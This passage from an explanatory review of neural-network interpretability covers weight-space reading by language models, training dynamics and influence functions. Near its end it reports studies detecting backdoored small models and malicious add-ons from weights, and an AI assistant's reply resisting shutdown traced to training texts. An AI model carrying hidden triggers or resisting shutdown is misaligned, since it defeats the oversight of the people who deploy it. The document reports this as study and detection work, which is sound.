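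*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which turns an activation vector into a ranked list of words the model is inclined to output. For each layer, the researchers calculate how a small change in the activations would affect the model's current and later output, and average this over 1,000 prompts. They then apply the average to the vector to produce the list. When they asked a model to count to five while introspecting, the lists included "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

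Gurnee and colleagues compare these representations to the global workspace, a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small part of its information available to many processes at once. When they suppressed the representations, the model still wrote fluently but did poorly at more complex reasoning. Anthropic says the representations are not involved in most of what a language model does. The method also works poorly for concepts that take more than one token, and its lists are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. It therefore gives a useful view of a small part of the model.

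### A dispute about the goal

Researchers disagree about whether to keep aiming for a full account. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the ambitious goal of developing something like a medical scan for AI models that could reliably detect most of their problems by 2027.

A month later, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott criticized this kind of ambition in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, published by AI Frontiers. They argued that years of effort had produced little of practical use and that nobody should expect to reduce such complex systems to mechanisms a person can follow. They preferred to start from broad patterns across many units.

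In late 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, led by Neel Nanda, moved from complete reverse engineering towards what it called "pragmatic" interpretability. The team would start from a specific safety problem, try simple methods first and measure whether they helped. The change was notable because Nanda had led the work on modular addition.

The Russian answers are a good argument for the pragmatic view, because the researchers found the faulty data without understanding most of the model. But that method works best when people already know something is wrong. To rule out a hidden problem, researchers would need to know what the unexplained parts of the model do. Lindsey and colleagues concede that finding nothing suspicious with their own method would be only slight evidence that a model was safe.

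## Can weights be understood without running the network?

Lindsey and colleagues trace how a model reaches an answer by running it on a prompt, so they learn nothing about behaviour that only other prompts would trigger. Atkinson (2024) points out in *Exploring Automated Weight Space Interpretability* that a network's weights and design together fully determine its output for every possible input. In principle, we could therefore learn everything a network does by studying its weights, without ever running it.

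### Multiplying tables of weights

An attention head in a language model selects which earlier words to take information from and passes on some information about them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage et al., 2021) showed how to study both steps by multiplying the head's tables of weights together.

Suppose a model knows only three words and represents each by two numbers:

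cat: (1, 0)

dog: (−0.5, 0.87)

hat: (−0.5, −0.87)

The model scores each possible next word by multiplying its final two activations by that word's two numbers and adding the products. When a certain head attends to a word, it applies the table [[0, 1], [1, 0]], which swaps the word's two numbers, and then the table [[0, 2], [2, 0]], which swaps them back and doubles them. The product of the two tables is [[2, 0], [0, 2]], which makes the doubling clear in a way that neither table does by itself. If the head attends to "cat", it passes on (2, 0), which raises the score of "cat" by 2 and lowers the other two scores by 1. The same calculation for "dog" and "hat" gives the same pattern. We have therefore found, without giving the model any text, that the head copies whatever word it attends to. We could have guessed this even without knowing the words' numbers, because doubling both of a word's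 numbers doesn't change their direction.

Another product of the head's tables shows which words it tends to attend to. Kundu (2026) explains in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that products across layers also show when one head uses the output of another. Researchers have used this framework to describe pairs of heads that continue repeated text. In "cat hat dog cat", the first head marks "hat" as the word that followed "cat", and the second uses this mark to predict "hat" again.

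These products describe only linear steps. Most language models also contain layers of units that apply a non-linear function, and no single table of numbers can represent what those units do.

### Inputs that share their units

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) found a way to read non-linear units in some small networks. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, they studied networks that had learned Boolean formulas, which combine true-or-false inputs with AND and OR. They examined the signs of the weights and which inputs shared the same pattern of units.

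Here is a made-up network of this kind, with four inputs and five units:

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Unit 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x*₁ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *x*₃ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| *x*₄ | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Every unit has a bias of −1 and replaces negative totals with zero. The network outputs "yes" if the five activations add up to more than 2. If *x*₁ and *x*₂ are both 1, units 1, 2 and 3 each have an activation of 1, so the sum is 3 and the output is "yes". If *x*₁ and *x*₃ are 1, only unit 3 is active, so the sum is 1 and the output is "no". The network therefore computes "(*x*₁ AND *x*₂) OR (*x*₃ AND *x*₄)", and we can tell from the table that *x*₁ is paired with *x*₂ because their rows are the same.

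Unit 3 is puzzling on its own, since any two inputs activate it, but it makes sense as part of two overlapping patterns. Adler and colleagues reported complete interpretations of several small networks trained by gradient descent, without looking at any activations. But they knew the networks had learned Boolean formulas, and nobody has as clear an idea of what to look for in a chatbot.

### What Astra had to work with

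In a blog post on 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three collaborators claimed that a language model could take over this kind of work. The model was GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had released in September, and they called what it did weight-space programming. Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* describes how quickly the post spread and led to speculation about AI systems that rewrite their own weights.

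Astra had different tools in different experiments. These are the main results, according to Kundu and to Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*:

| Task | What Astra could use | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Name the game each of four networks plays | Printed weights | 4 of 4 |
| Name the shape each of three image generators draws | Printed weights | 3 of 3 |
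| Repair a network that drives a car into a ramp and stalls | Printed weights, one reply | Success in all 1,024 test runs |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | The game's source code, one reply | 517 points |
| Find the heads that copy text in three small language models | Weights and Python | All the right heads |
| Tell a flattering language model from an honest one | Weights, without running the models | 0 of 4 |
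| The same | Attention patterns on prompts of its choice | 3 of 3 pairs |
| Write a network that plays Go | Python and up to 50 batches of games | Beat a trained network of the same size |
| Raise a small language model's score in mathematics | Python and runs of the model | From 7.9% to 48.1% |

The post's title claims that language models can "natively" read and write weights. Matthew Honnibal objected that this word covers very different conditions. By his count, only three experiments used only raw weights, and every experiment with a language model used Python.

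The improvement in mathematics attracted the most attention, but it provides the least evidence about reading weights. The small model had got stuck in a loop until it ran out of space on 93% of the problems, and Astra's edit reduced this to 33%. In Kundu's replication, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 raised the score to between 51% and 58% with a different edit, which affected only the last step, where the small model chooses its next word. Both edits removed an obstacle that the language models had been able to observe by running the small model.

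### A map in the first layer

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute repeated several of the experiments in three days. They describe their results as preliminary, and most come from one to five runs. Astra and Claude wrote most of the code for the study that tested them. The other studies of these claims are also preprints, and most of them used few runs.

Goworek and colleagues showed the four networks to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 three times each, and each model named the right game in all 12 of its runs. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each table of weights, both models' accuracy fell to chance, so their answers depended on the weights. This wasn't true of every language model. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered "Pac-Man" for the shuffled networks in 7 of 8 runs, with a median confidence of 80%.

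Willison (2026) reported in *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too* that a far smaller model could do one of the tasks. Goworek and colleagues gave that model 33 attempts per game, and it was right in 50 of 132 (38%). This is better than its 17 of 116 (15%) on shuffled weights, but much less impressive than a single success suggests.

People can identify the game from little more than the network's first layer. Each network receives a board of 10 by 10 squares, and the prompt lists which inputs stand for the player's piece, moving objects, rewards and obstacles. Every input has 32 outgoing weights. If a square never contained a certain kind of object during training, the corresponding input was always 0. The gradient for a first-layer weight is proportional to its input, so the gradient was always 0 too, and the weight kept its small starting value.

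We can therefore draw a map by calculating the combined size of each square's outgoing weights. If each square had two outgoing weights instead of 32, a square that mattered might have 0.6 and −0.8, for a combined size of √(0.36 + 0.64) = 1. An unused square with 0.03 and −0.04 would have a size of 0.05. In the Breakout network, the map for the player's piece shows the row the paddle moves along, and in the Pac-Man network it shows the corridors of the maze. Sean Goedecke, another critic, made such maps with a few lines of code and argued that language models are not superhuman at this task.

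To test whether Astra could read more than the layout, Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games that were not in the original experiment. One was Whac-A-Mole, in which moles pop up in nine holes. Astra found the holes and named the game in all three runs, but it incorrectly reported that the player collected a mole by stepping on it. The player had to choose the action "do nothing" to whack it. An earlier network had used only six of the nine holes, and Astra found exactly those six but called the game a treasure hunt.

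In the second game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship and has to dodge its bullets. Astra correctly worked out that the player travels down past moving hazards to a target in the bottom row, and that "up" has the same effect as doing nothing. It never identified the ship as the source of the hazards, and it called the game Frogger every time.

The third game was a shooter in which "up" and "down" fire at targets above and below the player. In one of three runs, Astra inferred that these actions must do something other than move the player, because the player never leaves the middle row yet the actions have strong, specialised weights. It suggested a shooting gallery, with 64% confidence. In the other two runs, it described the targets as things to catch.

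### Familiar names for unfamiliar networks

A language model that gives a familiar name to an unfamiliar game may be relying on prior knowledge. Nazmus Sakib Ahmed tested this in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* with networks that classify small images. He gave Claude Opus 5.5 about 125,000 weights as text, without tools or class names.

One network was trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of photographs in ten classes. In the usual order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Claude found this split in the last layer's weights and identified the dataset as CIFAR-10. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude still found that these four outputs belonged together, but it misidentified every pair of classes it interpreted because it assumed the usual order. For example, it took output 2 for birds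 when that output now stood for aeroplanes.

So Claude had calculated the split but remembered the names. Other answers fit this pattern. Claude said that a network trained to classify satellite images, which it did with 99.57% accuracy, classified animal photographs, and it named an output "frog" when the output's main feature responded most to trees. Claude's best guess was still CIFAR-10 after Ahmed shuffled the weights.

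Some of Claude's calculations were impressive, though. Ahmed had stopped training one network after only three steps, and Claude inferred that there had been about three from running averages stored with the network's weights. With the software's default settings, each step moves such an average a tenth of the way towards the current data, so after three steps 0.9³, or 73%, of the starting value remains. Anyone who knows the starting value can use this to estimate the number of steps. Ahmed tested only one language model, mostly with a single run per condition, and he points out that his results don't refute the claims about Astra.

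Kundu found the same division in a larger set of tests. In all 15 runs on small language models, Claude's list of copying heads included the one that Kundu had measured. Each time, Claude also said that the training text was English, although some of the models had learned Python code or romanised Japanese. It correctly identified all ten untrained networks as untrained.

In *Mixed Signals*, Varam, Aminosharieh Najafi and Atienza (2026) trained networks with 2,730 weights to interpret brain recordings, for example to tell whether a person's eyes were open or closed. Three language models then had to say which of six tasks, three real and three decoys, a network had learned. The best score was 0.33, compared with 0.29 on control networks that had random weights or were trained on shuffled labels. A language model that named the same real task every time would also have scored about 0.33. Claude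 usually recognised the data set from the electrodes and the sampling rate, then chose the best-known task for it.

Yet Claude did well when it could run such networks. Varam and colleagues trained three networks for heart recordings that each relied on a flaw in the recordings, such as mains hum, and Claude identified all three flaws. It also reported no flaw in a network that had none.

### When the reader may calculate

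Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, measured how much difference running a network makes. They simulated patients with a type of brain haemorrhage and trained networks to predict who would die. In most of the data they planted one unusual relationship, such as a laboratory value that raised the risk only above 6. Astra had to describe each network with a simple formula, and the researchers checked whether the formula contained the planted relationship.

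| Weights in the network | Tool | Relationship recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 353 | None | 12 of 12 |
| 1,217 | None | 5 of 6 |
| 3,457 | None | 4 of 6 |
| 353 to 38,401 | Calculator | 39 of 39 |

For the networks with 3,457 weights, the formulas were also often poor overall. Some predicted the network's output less accurately than guessing its average every time would have. According to Astra's replies, this happened because it could not carry out all the calculations it had planned. Instead, it worked out how the output changes near one typical patient and assumed that the same slopes held everywhere.

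Slopes calculated at a typical patient, even if correct, describe only patients close to that one. For example, one of the planted relationships raises the risk only if two laboratory values, each between 0 and 10, are both high. For the typical patient, whose values are both 5, it adds 0.4 to the log odds, and the slope for each value is also 0.4 per unit. If we extend these slopes to a patient with values of 8 and 2, we predict 0.4, because the increase for one value cancels the decrease for the other. The correct number is 0.004, because one value is low.

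On small networks, Astra did more than recognise a familiar pattern of numbers. Liu and Yang reordered the hidden units in two networks with 105 weights and flipped the signs of half of those units, which changes the weights but not the function each network computes. Astra still found the same relationships, with almost the same strengths (2.44 instead of 2.35, and 1.71 instead of 1.72).

The calculator let Astra run Python code. In 27 of the 39 successful runs, the code could use the network's weights and its predictions. In the other 12, it could use only the predictions, with no measurable difference in accuracy.

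This is strong evidence against reading weights to find out what a small network computes, since experiments on the network worked equally well. It doesn't show whether weights help reveal the steps of the computation, because Liu and Yang scored only the function. A formula that fit the network's predictions would have passed even if the network used different steps to produce them.

An accurate description of a network can also mislead people about the patients. In networks without a planted relationship, Astra with a calculator listed three to eight "unexpected" effects per run. These effects were present in the networks, and Astra gave their sizes correctly, but they came from noise in the training data.

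### Reading numbers and combining them

A language model can learn to read weights more accurately. In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a language model with 3 billion weights to predict a tiny transformer's output for a given input from its weights. Each transformer had about 2,000 weights, and the language model kept receiving new transformers, so it couldn't memorise them.

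The language model learned to multiply a row of weights by a list of activations and add the results. But when it had to do several such steps at once, its accuracy stuck at 45% because it had learned a shortcut that ignores the weights of the layer in question. A connection bypasses that layer and already carries part of the answer, and Kabra and colleagues found that a classifier could score 45.1% without using the layer's weights.

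They then had the language model do one multiplication at a time, while ordinary code applied the non-linear functions and passed the results on. With this help, the model correctly predicted 99% of the outputs of new transformers. The difficulty had been combining the steps, as it was for Astra on the larger medical networks.

Simulating a network like this is another way of running it, so the 99% doesn't mean that the language model understood the transformers. It is hard to say exactly where studying the weights ends and running the network begins. Multiplication is analysis when it combines two tables of weights, but it is the first step of a run when it combines a table of weights with an input. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), a benchmark of 42 tasks, separates the two with software that monitors the arithmetic for the chain of operations that makes up a run. Limiting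 the amount of calculation wouldn't have worked, because common ways of analysing a table of weights take more of it than a run does.

Ten of the tasks require reading weights without running the network, such as finding the heads that continue repeated text in a model whose input and output layers are missing. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.744 out of 1 on these tasks, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol scored 0.928. Claude scored 0.404 on the 13 repair tasks, so reading weights seems easier than predicting what a change will do. The scores come from one or two attempts per task and may be too low, because attempts that the software flagged as possible cheating count as 0 until a person reviews them.

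### A network turned back into a program

In one case, language models worked out a whole network without running it. Astra had written a network for Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. Goworek and colleagues gave the network's weights and the game's source code to Claude Opus 5.5 and, separately, to another copy of Astra. Both could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network or simulate the game.

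Each wrote a Python program to imitate the network, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that the researchers tested. The two accounts of the mechanism also agreed. Two of the first-layer units detect the ball's direction. The other four compute which column the ball will come down in, allowing for bounces off the walls, and the second layer then moves the paddle there. No connection leads from the bricks to the output, so the bricks don't affect the network's moves.

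This meets a high standard because it gives the steps as well as the function and makes testable predictions, for example that rearranging the bricks will never change the network's next move. Both language models wrote programs that matched the network's outputs in every board situation, even when the prompt didn't mention the game.

But no training procedure had produced this network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero, and it uses only 6 of the 32 units in its first layer. The weights into its second layer are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. Goworek and colleagues compared Astra's network with one trained by gradient descent, in which nearly all the weights were in use and their median size was 0.08. If a unit's function levels off at 1, as tanh does, a weight of 200 turns inputs of 1 and 2 both into 1, so the unit works like a switch. A weight of 0.08 turns them into 0.08 and 0.16,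 and the rest of the computation depends on the exact amounts.

Astra chose its weights to carry out a plan, with one job for each unit. Gradient descent doesn't require units to have separate jobs, so it can spread one feature over many units or make one unit serve several features, as in superposition. The networks that Goworek and colleagues turned back into programs were all written by language models, so their success doesn't show that anyone could do the same with a trained network of the same size.

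Andreas Maier, a third critic, argued that writing a network in this way amounts to compiling a program, as the compiler Tracr does. Good evidence supports this. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, could write a Python program that scored 580 at Breakout, while its networks scored only about 31, so it knew how to play before it could put the strategy into weights. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) examines 21 transformers that language models had written for language tasks, in which 99% of the weights are exactly zero and 95% of the rest are small whole numbers or powers of two.

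Goworek and colleagues also tried a task for which nobody has a short program. They asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, without showing Astra any images. Its three networks averaged about 50% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%, and a trained network of the same design reaches 96.7%. The trained network must contain something that Astra couldn't write down as a plan, and a reader of trained weights would have to explain that part.

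### Looking for hidden faults

People who hope to understand a model from its weights are often concerned about safety. For example, a model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input includes a secret trigger, so running the model on ordinary inputs won't reveal it.

Goworek and colleagues gave Astra the weights of two small language models, one of which they had corrupted so that a trigger would make it misbehave. Astra could open the files but had no Python. When the corruption had been present throughout training, Astra identified the corrupted model in 10 of 10 runs. When the researchers had added it after training, Astra was right in 7 of 10 runs. Guessing would do at least that well 17% of the time.

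The perfect score is less informative than it looks. The researchers had trained the first corrupted model separately from the clean one, so the two differed in many ways. Astra noticed that some rare symbols had clearly been used in training only one of the models, and it took them for the trigger. The symbols probably came from what the corrupted model had learned to write. Astra never identified the trigger or described the misbehaviour.

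In another test, Astra had to pick the malicious one of two small add-ons to a language model, and it was right in 23 of 32 cases. Guessing would do this well only about 1% of the time, but the test used only four different add-ons. Again, Astra couldn't identify what the malicious add-ons did. Astra did no better than chance when the add-on contained a backdoor.

Kabra and colleagues trained a language model to answer simple questions about a transformer's weights, such as whether it has units that are never active. They then used the model's answers to search for backdoors, which were not part of its training. For one kind of backdoor, the method flagged 94% of the affected transformers and 20% of the clean ones. If 10 in 1,000 transformers had a backdoor, it would flag about 9 of them and 198 clean ones, so fewer than 1 in 20 flagged transformers would have a backdoor. Over a wider range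 of backdoors, the method's AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.81.

They also tried starting this training from the language model that had learned to simulate transformers, but the AUC was then only 0.73. On balance, being able to calculate what a network does didn't help the model detect that something was wrong with the network. Kabra and colleagues accept that their method detects statistical signs of a backdoor rather than its mechanism, so a warning can help people decide where to look but doesn't explain the weights.

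### Does a machine's reading count as human reasoning?

Astra's way of reading weights may be more familiar than it seems. Neel Nanda said it was best to think of the result as Astra being good at old-school mechanistic interpretability "rather than anything spooky". For instance, Astra found the copying heads by multiplying tables of weights, as Elhage and colleagues had done, although Takehi's team had never mentioned that method. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told Hindustan Times that the ability had probably emerged only because Astra's training included similar experiments that people had done earlier.

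If so, Astra is using a human method, but its answers don't always explain how a network works. OpenAI doesn't show Astra's full reasoning, and a language model's account of its own steps can be wrong, as it was when Claude described how it had added 36 and 59. When Astra is given thousands of numbers and answers "Pong", people learn which game the network plays, but not how its weights produce its moves.

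The Breakout program is different because nobody has to trust the language model that wrote it. A person can read the program, follow the ball's predicted path to the paddle and compare the result with the network's moves. Mathematicians accept a proof that a computer found if they can check its steps, and it seems reasonable to judge explanations of networks the same way. By this standard, the program is a human-understandable explanation of a network's weights, but Astra's correct guesses about malicious add-ons are not.

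## Can training explain why the weights have the values they have?

A program that imitates a network shows what the network's weights do, but not why a particular weight is 0.37 instead of 0.2. In a regression, a formula gives the value of each coefficient, and in a decision tree, anyone with the data can repeat the comparison that selected each threshold. To explain the value of a neural network's weight, we have to look at what happened during training.

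### A complete record

Under gradient descent, a weight's final value is its starting value plus all its updates. The weight in the first section's delivery model started at 3, and its updates were 0.8, 0.48, 0.288 and so on, each 0.6 times the previous one. They add up to 2, so the weight ends at 5.

The same kind of sum exists for every weight in a network of any size. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* points out that researchers can record every weight, activation and gradient during training. Storage is a practical problem, because a model with a billion weights takes up 2 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, and copies from 100,000 training steps would take up 200 terabytes. But researchers don't need to keep every copy. *GUILD* (2026), a paper on training robots, describes REPLAY, a method that saves a few versions of a model and reconstructs any version in between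 by repeating the updates since the last saved one.

This record contains every cause of the final value, but it doesn't yet explain that value. If the delivery model had started at 10, its updates would have been −2, −1.2, −0.72 and so on. These add up to −5, so the weight would again have ended at 5. Neither record shows that the starting value made no difference, or that the weight is 5 because the deliveries took five minutes per kilometre. To learn either, we need to know what would have happened with a different start or different data.

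### Two weights and where they started

In some models, the starting values do make a difference. Suppose a model multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the product of the two weights should be 1. Under gradient flow, an idealised form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, the weights change at these rates:

*w*₁: *w*₂(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)

*w*₂: *w*₁(1 − *w*₁*w*₂)

The square of *w*₁ changes at 2*w*₁ times the rate of *w*₁, which is 2*w*₁*w*₂(1 − *w*₁*w*₂). The square of *w*₂ changes at exactly the same rate, so *w*₁² − *w*₂² stays constant throughout training. Only one pair of positive weights has both this difference of squares and a product of 1, so we can calculate where training ends:

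| Start | *w*₁² − *w*₂² | End |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 and 0 | 2.25 | 1.62 and 0.62 |
| 0.5 and 0 | 0.25 | 1.06 and 0.94 |
| 10 and 0 | 100 | 10.00 and 0.10 |

All three models compute the same function, and their starting points exactly explain why their weights differ. The rule also explains a result from the first section. With a target of 6, training led to weights of 2 and 3 whether it started from 0 and 2.24 or from 1 and 2.45. The squares differ by about 5 in each of these three pairs.

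*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) derives this constant from a symmetry. The error stays the same if we multiply one weight by a number and divide the other by the same number. A theorem from physics links symmetries of this kind to quantities that don't change.

Non-linear networks have similar constants. For a unit that replaces negative totals with zero, the constant is the sum of the squares of its incoming weights and bias, minus the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. An earlier section described two equivalent versions of a unit, with first weights of 2 and 20. Their constants are 13.75 and about 1,400, respectively. We can therefore use the starting values, but not the function, to explain why the weight is 2 instead of 20.

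In the last row of the table, *w*₁ hardly moves, so it is about 10 almost entirely because it started at 10. The same can happen in a whole network. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* reproduces an experiment in which a network with 200 units was trained to imitate one with three. When the researchers scaled down the larger network's output, its weights grew a lot and lined up with those of the three units. When they scaled the output up, the weights barely moved, although the error still fell. Nearly every weight then has its value because of the random start, and tiny changes to many weights together produce the function.

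Real training takes steps of finite size, and that size also affects the result. If each step changes the two weights by 0.1 times the rates above, the start at 1.5 and 0 leads to 1.61 and 0.62. With a learning rate of 0.7 instead of 0.1, it leads to 1.22 and 0.82. Training with steps that large can't settle at 1.62 and 0.62, because the error curves so sharply there that each step overshoots by more than the last. The curvature there is 1.62² + 0.62² = 3.01, above the limit of 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 2 / 0.7 = 2.86.

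When researchers train typical networks on all the data at every step, the curvature of the loss usually rises to about 2 divided by the learning rate and then stays there. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, gradient flow with a penalty on curvature can now model the whole path of this kind of training well for realistic networks. However, most networks train on small random batches, for which similar results exist only in more specialised settings.

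### What a network learns first

Saxe and colleagues extended the two-weight analysis to deep linear networks, which have several layers but no non-linear function. A single table of weights can compute anything such a network can, but the network learns differently because its layers are multiplied together.

Suppose a network has to list the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each has one property of its own: the canary flies, the salmon swims, the oak has bark and the rose has petals. We can split this data into four independent patterns, such as the contrast between animals and plants together with the properties that go with it. Each pattern has a strength *s*, and the network learns it in the same way as the two-weight model learns a product of *s*. If the product starts at *u*₀, its value at time *t* is

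*u*(*t*) = *s*e^(2*st*) / (e^(2*st*) − 1 + *s*/*u*₀)

With a starting value of 0.001 for every pattern, the network learns them in this order:

| Pattern | Strength | Time until half learned |
|---|---|---|
| What all four have in common | 2.65 | 1.5 |
| Animals and plants | 1.73 | 2.2 |
| Canary and salmon | 1 | 3.5 |
| Oak and rose | 1 | 3.5 |

The network therefore separates animals from plants before it separates the canary from the salmon. In between, when it has learned the first two patterns but not the others, it should wrongly output 0.5 for "flies" for both the canary and the salmon.

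In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) compare such errors to the false beliefs that children temporarily hold as they learn. They also show that a non-linear network from an earlier study learned in the same order, first separating animals from plants, then birds from fish and trees from flowers, and finally individual items from one another.

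This theory explains how the product of the layers grows, but it doesn't determine the individual weights. If we rotate the activations of the middle layer and reverse the rotation in the next layer, the network computes the same function with different weights. As in the two-weight model, the starting values determine which of these sets of weights training produces.

The exact solution assumes uncorrelated inputs, a small learning rate and a special arrangement of starting weights, although small random starting weights give nearly the same curves. Real inputs are rarely uncorrelated. For example, neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated. In the 2013 paper, a network with tanh units learned at roughly the predicted times, but Saxe and colleagues warn that this probably depends on the task.

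### The widest margin

Logistic regression has no best finite weights when the inputs separate the two outcomes perfectly, so the weights grow for as long as training continues. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that the ratios between the weights still approach those of the widest-margin solution, whatever the starting point. This solution puts the boundary between the two groups as far as possible from the nearest examples.

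Suppose a late delivery was 2 km longer than average and had one parcel more than average, while a punctual delivery was 4 km shorter and had one parcel fewer. If the model has no constant term, the widest-margin solution gives distance twice the weight of parcels, matching the late delivery's 2-to-1 ratio. The punctual delivery doesn't affect this ratio because it is further from the boundary.

This happens because an example's influence on an update shrinks exponentially as the model becomes more confident about it. With weights of 4 and 2, the model's total is 10 for the late delivery and −18 for the punctual one, so the late delivery has about 3,000 (e⁸) times as much influence. From then on, nearly every update is a multiple of (2, 1), and as the weights grow, their starting values matter less and less.

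This happens very slowly. The deviation from the final ratio shrinks in proportion to 1/log *t*, where *t* is the number of steps, so halving the deviation that remains after 1,000 steps takes about a million steps. A model whose training stops earlier still shows traces of its initial weights.

The theorem applies to linear models trained by plain gradient descent with small enough steps, on examples that can all be classified correctly. Soudry and colleagues point out that Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight, tends to reach different solutions. This seriously limits how well the theorem applies to language models, because developers usually train them with Adam or similar methods. Language models also can't predict all their training text correctly, since the same words can continue in different ways.

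Other researchers have proved widest-margin results for some non-linear networks. The theorem may also help explain why trained models work on new data. Vardi (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*, notes that only some of the weights that fit the training data generalise well, and that a wide margin comes with a mathematical guarantee of good generalisation.

### Why the weights form waves

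Nanda and colleagues found waves in the weights of a network that had learned modular addition, but this did not explain why training produces them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, derived these waves by finding the weights that give the widest margin. For modular addition, the margin is the smallest gap, across all sums, between the score of the correct answer and that of the highest-scoring wrong answer. Larger weights would widen any gap, so they compared only networks whose weights have the same overall size.

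They studied networks like Gromov's, with one layer of units that square the sum of their inputs. They proved that in every such network with the widest possible margin, each unit's weights form waves of a single frequency, with shifts that satisfy *φ*₃ = *φ*₁ + *φ*₂, and every possible frequency appears in at least one unit. Gromov had already written down a formula for these weights.

A unit uses a single frequency because mixing frequencies would contribute less to the gap for weights of the same overall size. Each unit has three lists of weights, for the first number, the second number and the answer. Its average contribution to the gap is proportional to a sum over frequencies, in which each term is the product of that frequency's strengths in the three lists. Suppose the squared strengths in each list add up to 1. If a unit uses only one frequency, the sum is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If it spreads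 its weights evenly over four frequencies, each has a strength of 0.5 in each list, and the sum is only 4 × 0.5³ = 0.5.

Morwani and colleagues used the same approach for a task in which a network receives ten inputs, each 1 or −1, and must multiply four of them. The theory predicts that each active unit's weights are zero for the six irrelevant inputs and equal in magnitude for the other four, and trained networks matched this. The theory comes close to explaining individual weights, because it leaves only their signs and the overall size of each unit undetermined.

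The proof for modular addition requires that the network trains on every possible sum and has at least 4(*p* − 1) units, or 448 for addition modulo 113. It also assumes a very weak penalty on an unusual measure of the weights' size. It describes the best solution under these conditions but doesn't prove that gradient descent finds it. In experiments, almost all of the strength in each unit's input weights was in one frequency, which suggests that gradient descent does find it. With ordinary units and an ordinary penalty, the share was about 90%. The transformer that Nanda and colleagues analysed is further from the proof's conditions because it trained on only 30% of the sums. It also relies on only five frequencies, and the theorem doesn't explain that number.

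Knowing why weights have their values doesn't always reveal the steps the network carries out. Morwani and colleagues also predicted that the weights of networks that combine shuffles of five cards would consist of matrix entries. But a network can use those entries either to multiply matrices or to sort shuffles into cosets, as the dispute over shuffles showed.

### Tracing a model back to its examples

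For large models, researchers have mostly asked a narrower historical question: which training examples made a model behave as it does? Influence functions, an older tool from statistics, estimate how the weights would change if we added one example to the training data:

change in weights ≈ −(1/*N*) *H*⁻¹*g*

*N* is the number of training examples, and *g* is the slope of the new example's error at the current weights. *H* is the curvature of the average error on the existing data, which measures how sharply that error rises when the weights change.

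Suppose a model with a single weight was trained on ten deliveries of 2 km that each took 10 minutes, so its weight is 5. We add a delivery of 2 km that took 16 minutes. If the error is half the squared difference, the slope is −(16 − 10) × 2 = −12 and the curvature is 2² = 4. The formula predicts that the weight will change by 12 / (4 × 10) = 0.3. Retraining on all 11 deliveries gives a weight of 5.27, so the actual change is 0.27, close to the estimate.

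*H* has a row and a column for every weight, so it is far too big to calculate for a language model. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) used an approximation that treats the layers as independent, and applied it to models with up to 52 billion weights.

Grosse and colleagues examined an AI assistant's reply that it did not want to be shut down. For a model with 810 million weights, the 20 most influential training texts merely shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing". For the largest model, the top texts shared few words with the reply but had a similar theme. In one, the computer Hal pleads with a spaceship's crew to stay, and in another, a man struggles to survive in a desert. The researchers suggest that such role-playing comes from imitation rather than sophisticated planning. They also found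 that influence was usually spread over many texts, so typical behaviour did not come from memorising a handful of them.

These results may not show what retraining would do, because earlier studies found that influence functions predict it poorly for modern neural networks. The formula assumes that training reaches a single best set of weights, but networks have many equally good ones, and training usually stops before reaching any of them. Grosse and colleagues therefore interpret the formula as estimating what would happen if the finished model learned one more example while staying close to its current weights and outputs. They checked their approximation against this effect rather than against retraining from scratch, and they expect it to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits.

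Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests, partly, they say, because a model's weights can change without its behaviour changing. So the link between the shutdown reply and the story about Hal is a plausible hypothesis that nobody has confirmed by training a 52-billion-weight model without such stories.

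### Turning the record into an explanation

Newer methods differentiate through the whole training run instead of looking only at its end. They calculate how the final result would change if a training example had counted slightly more or less at every step, including all the later effects of that change.

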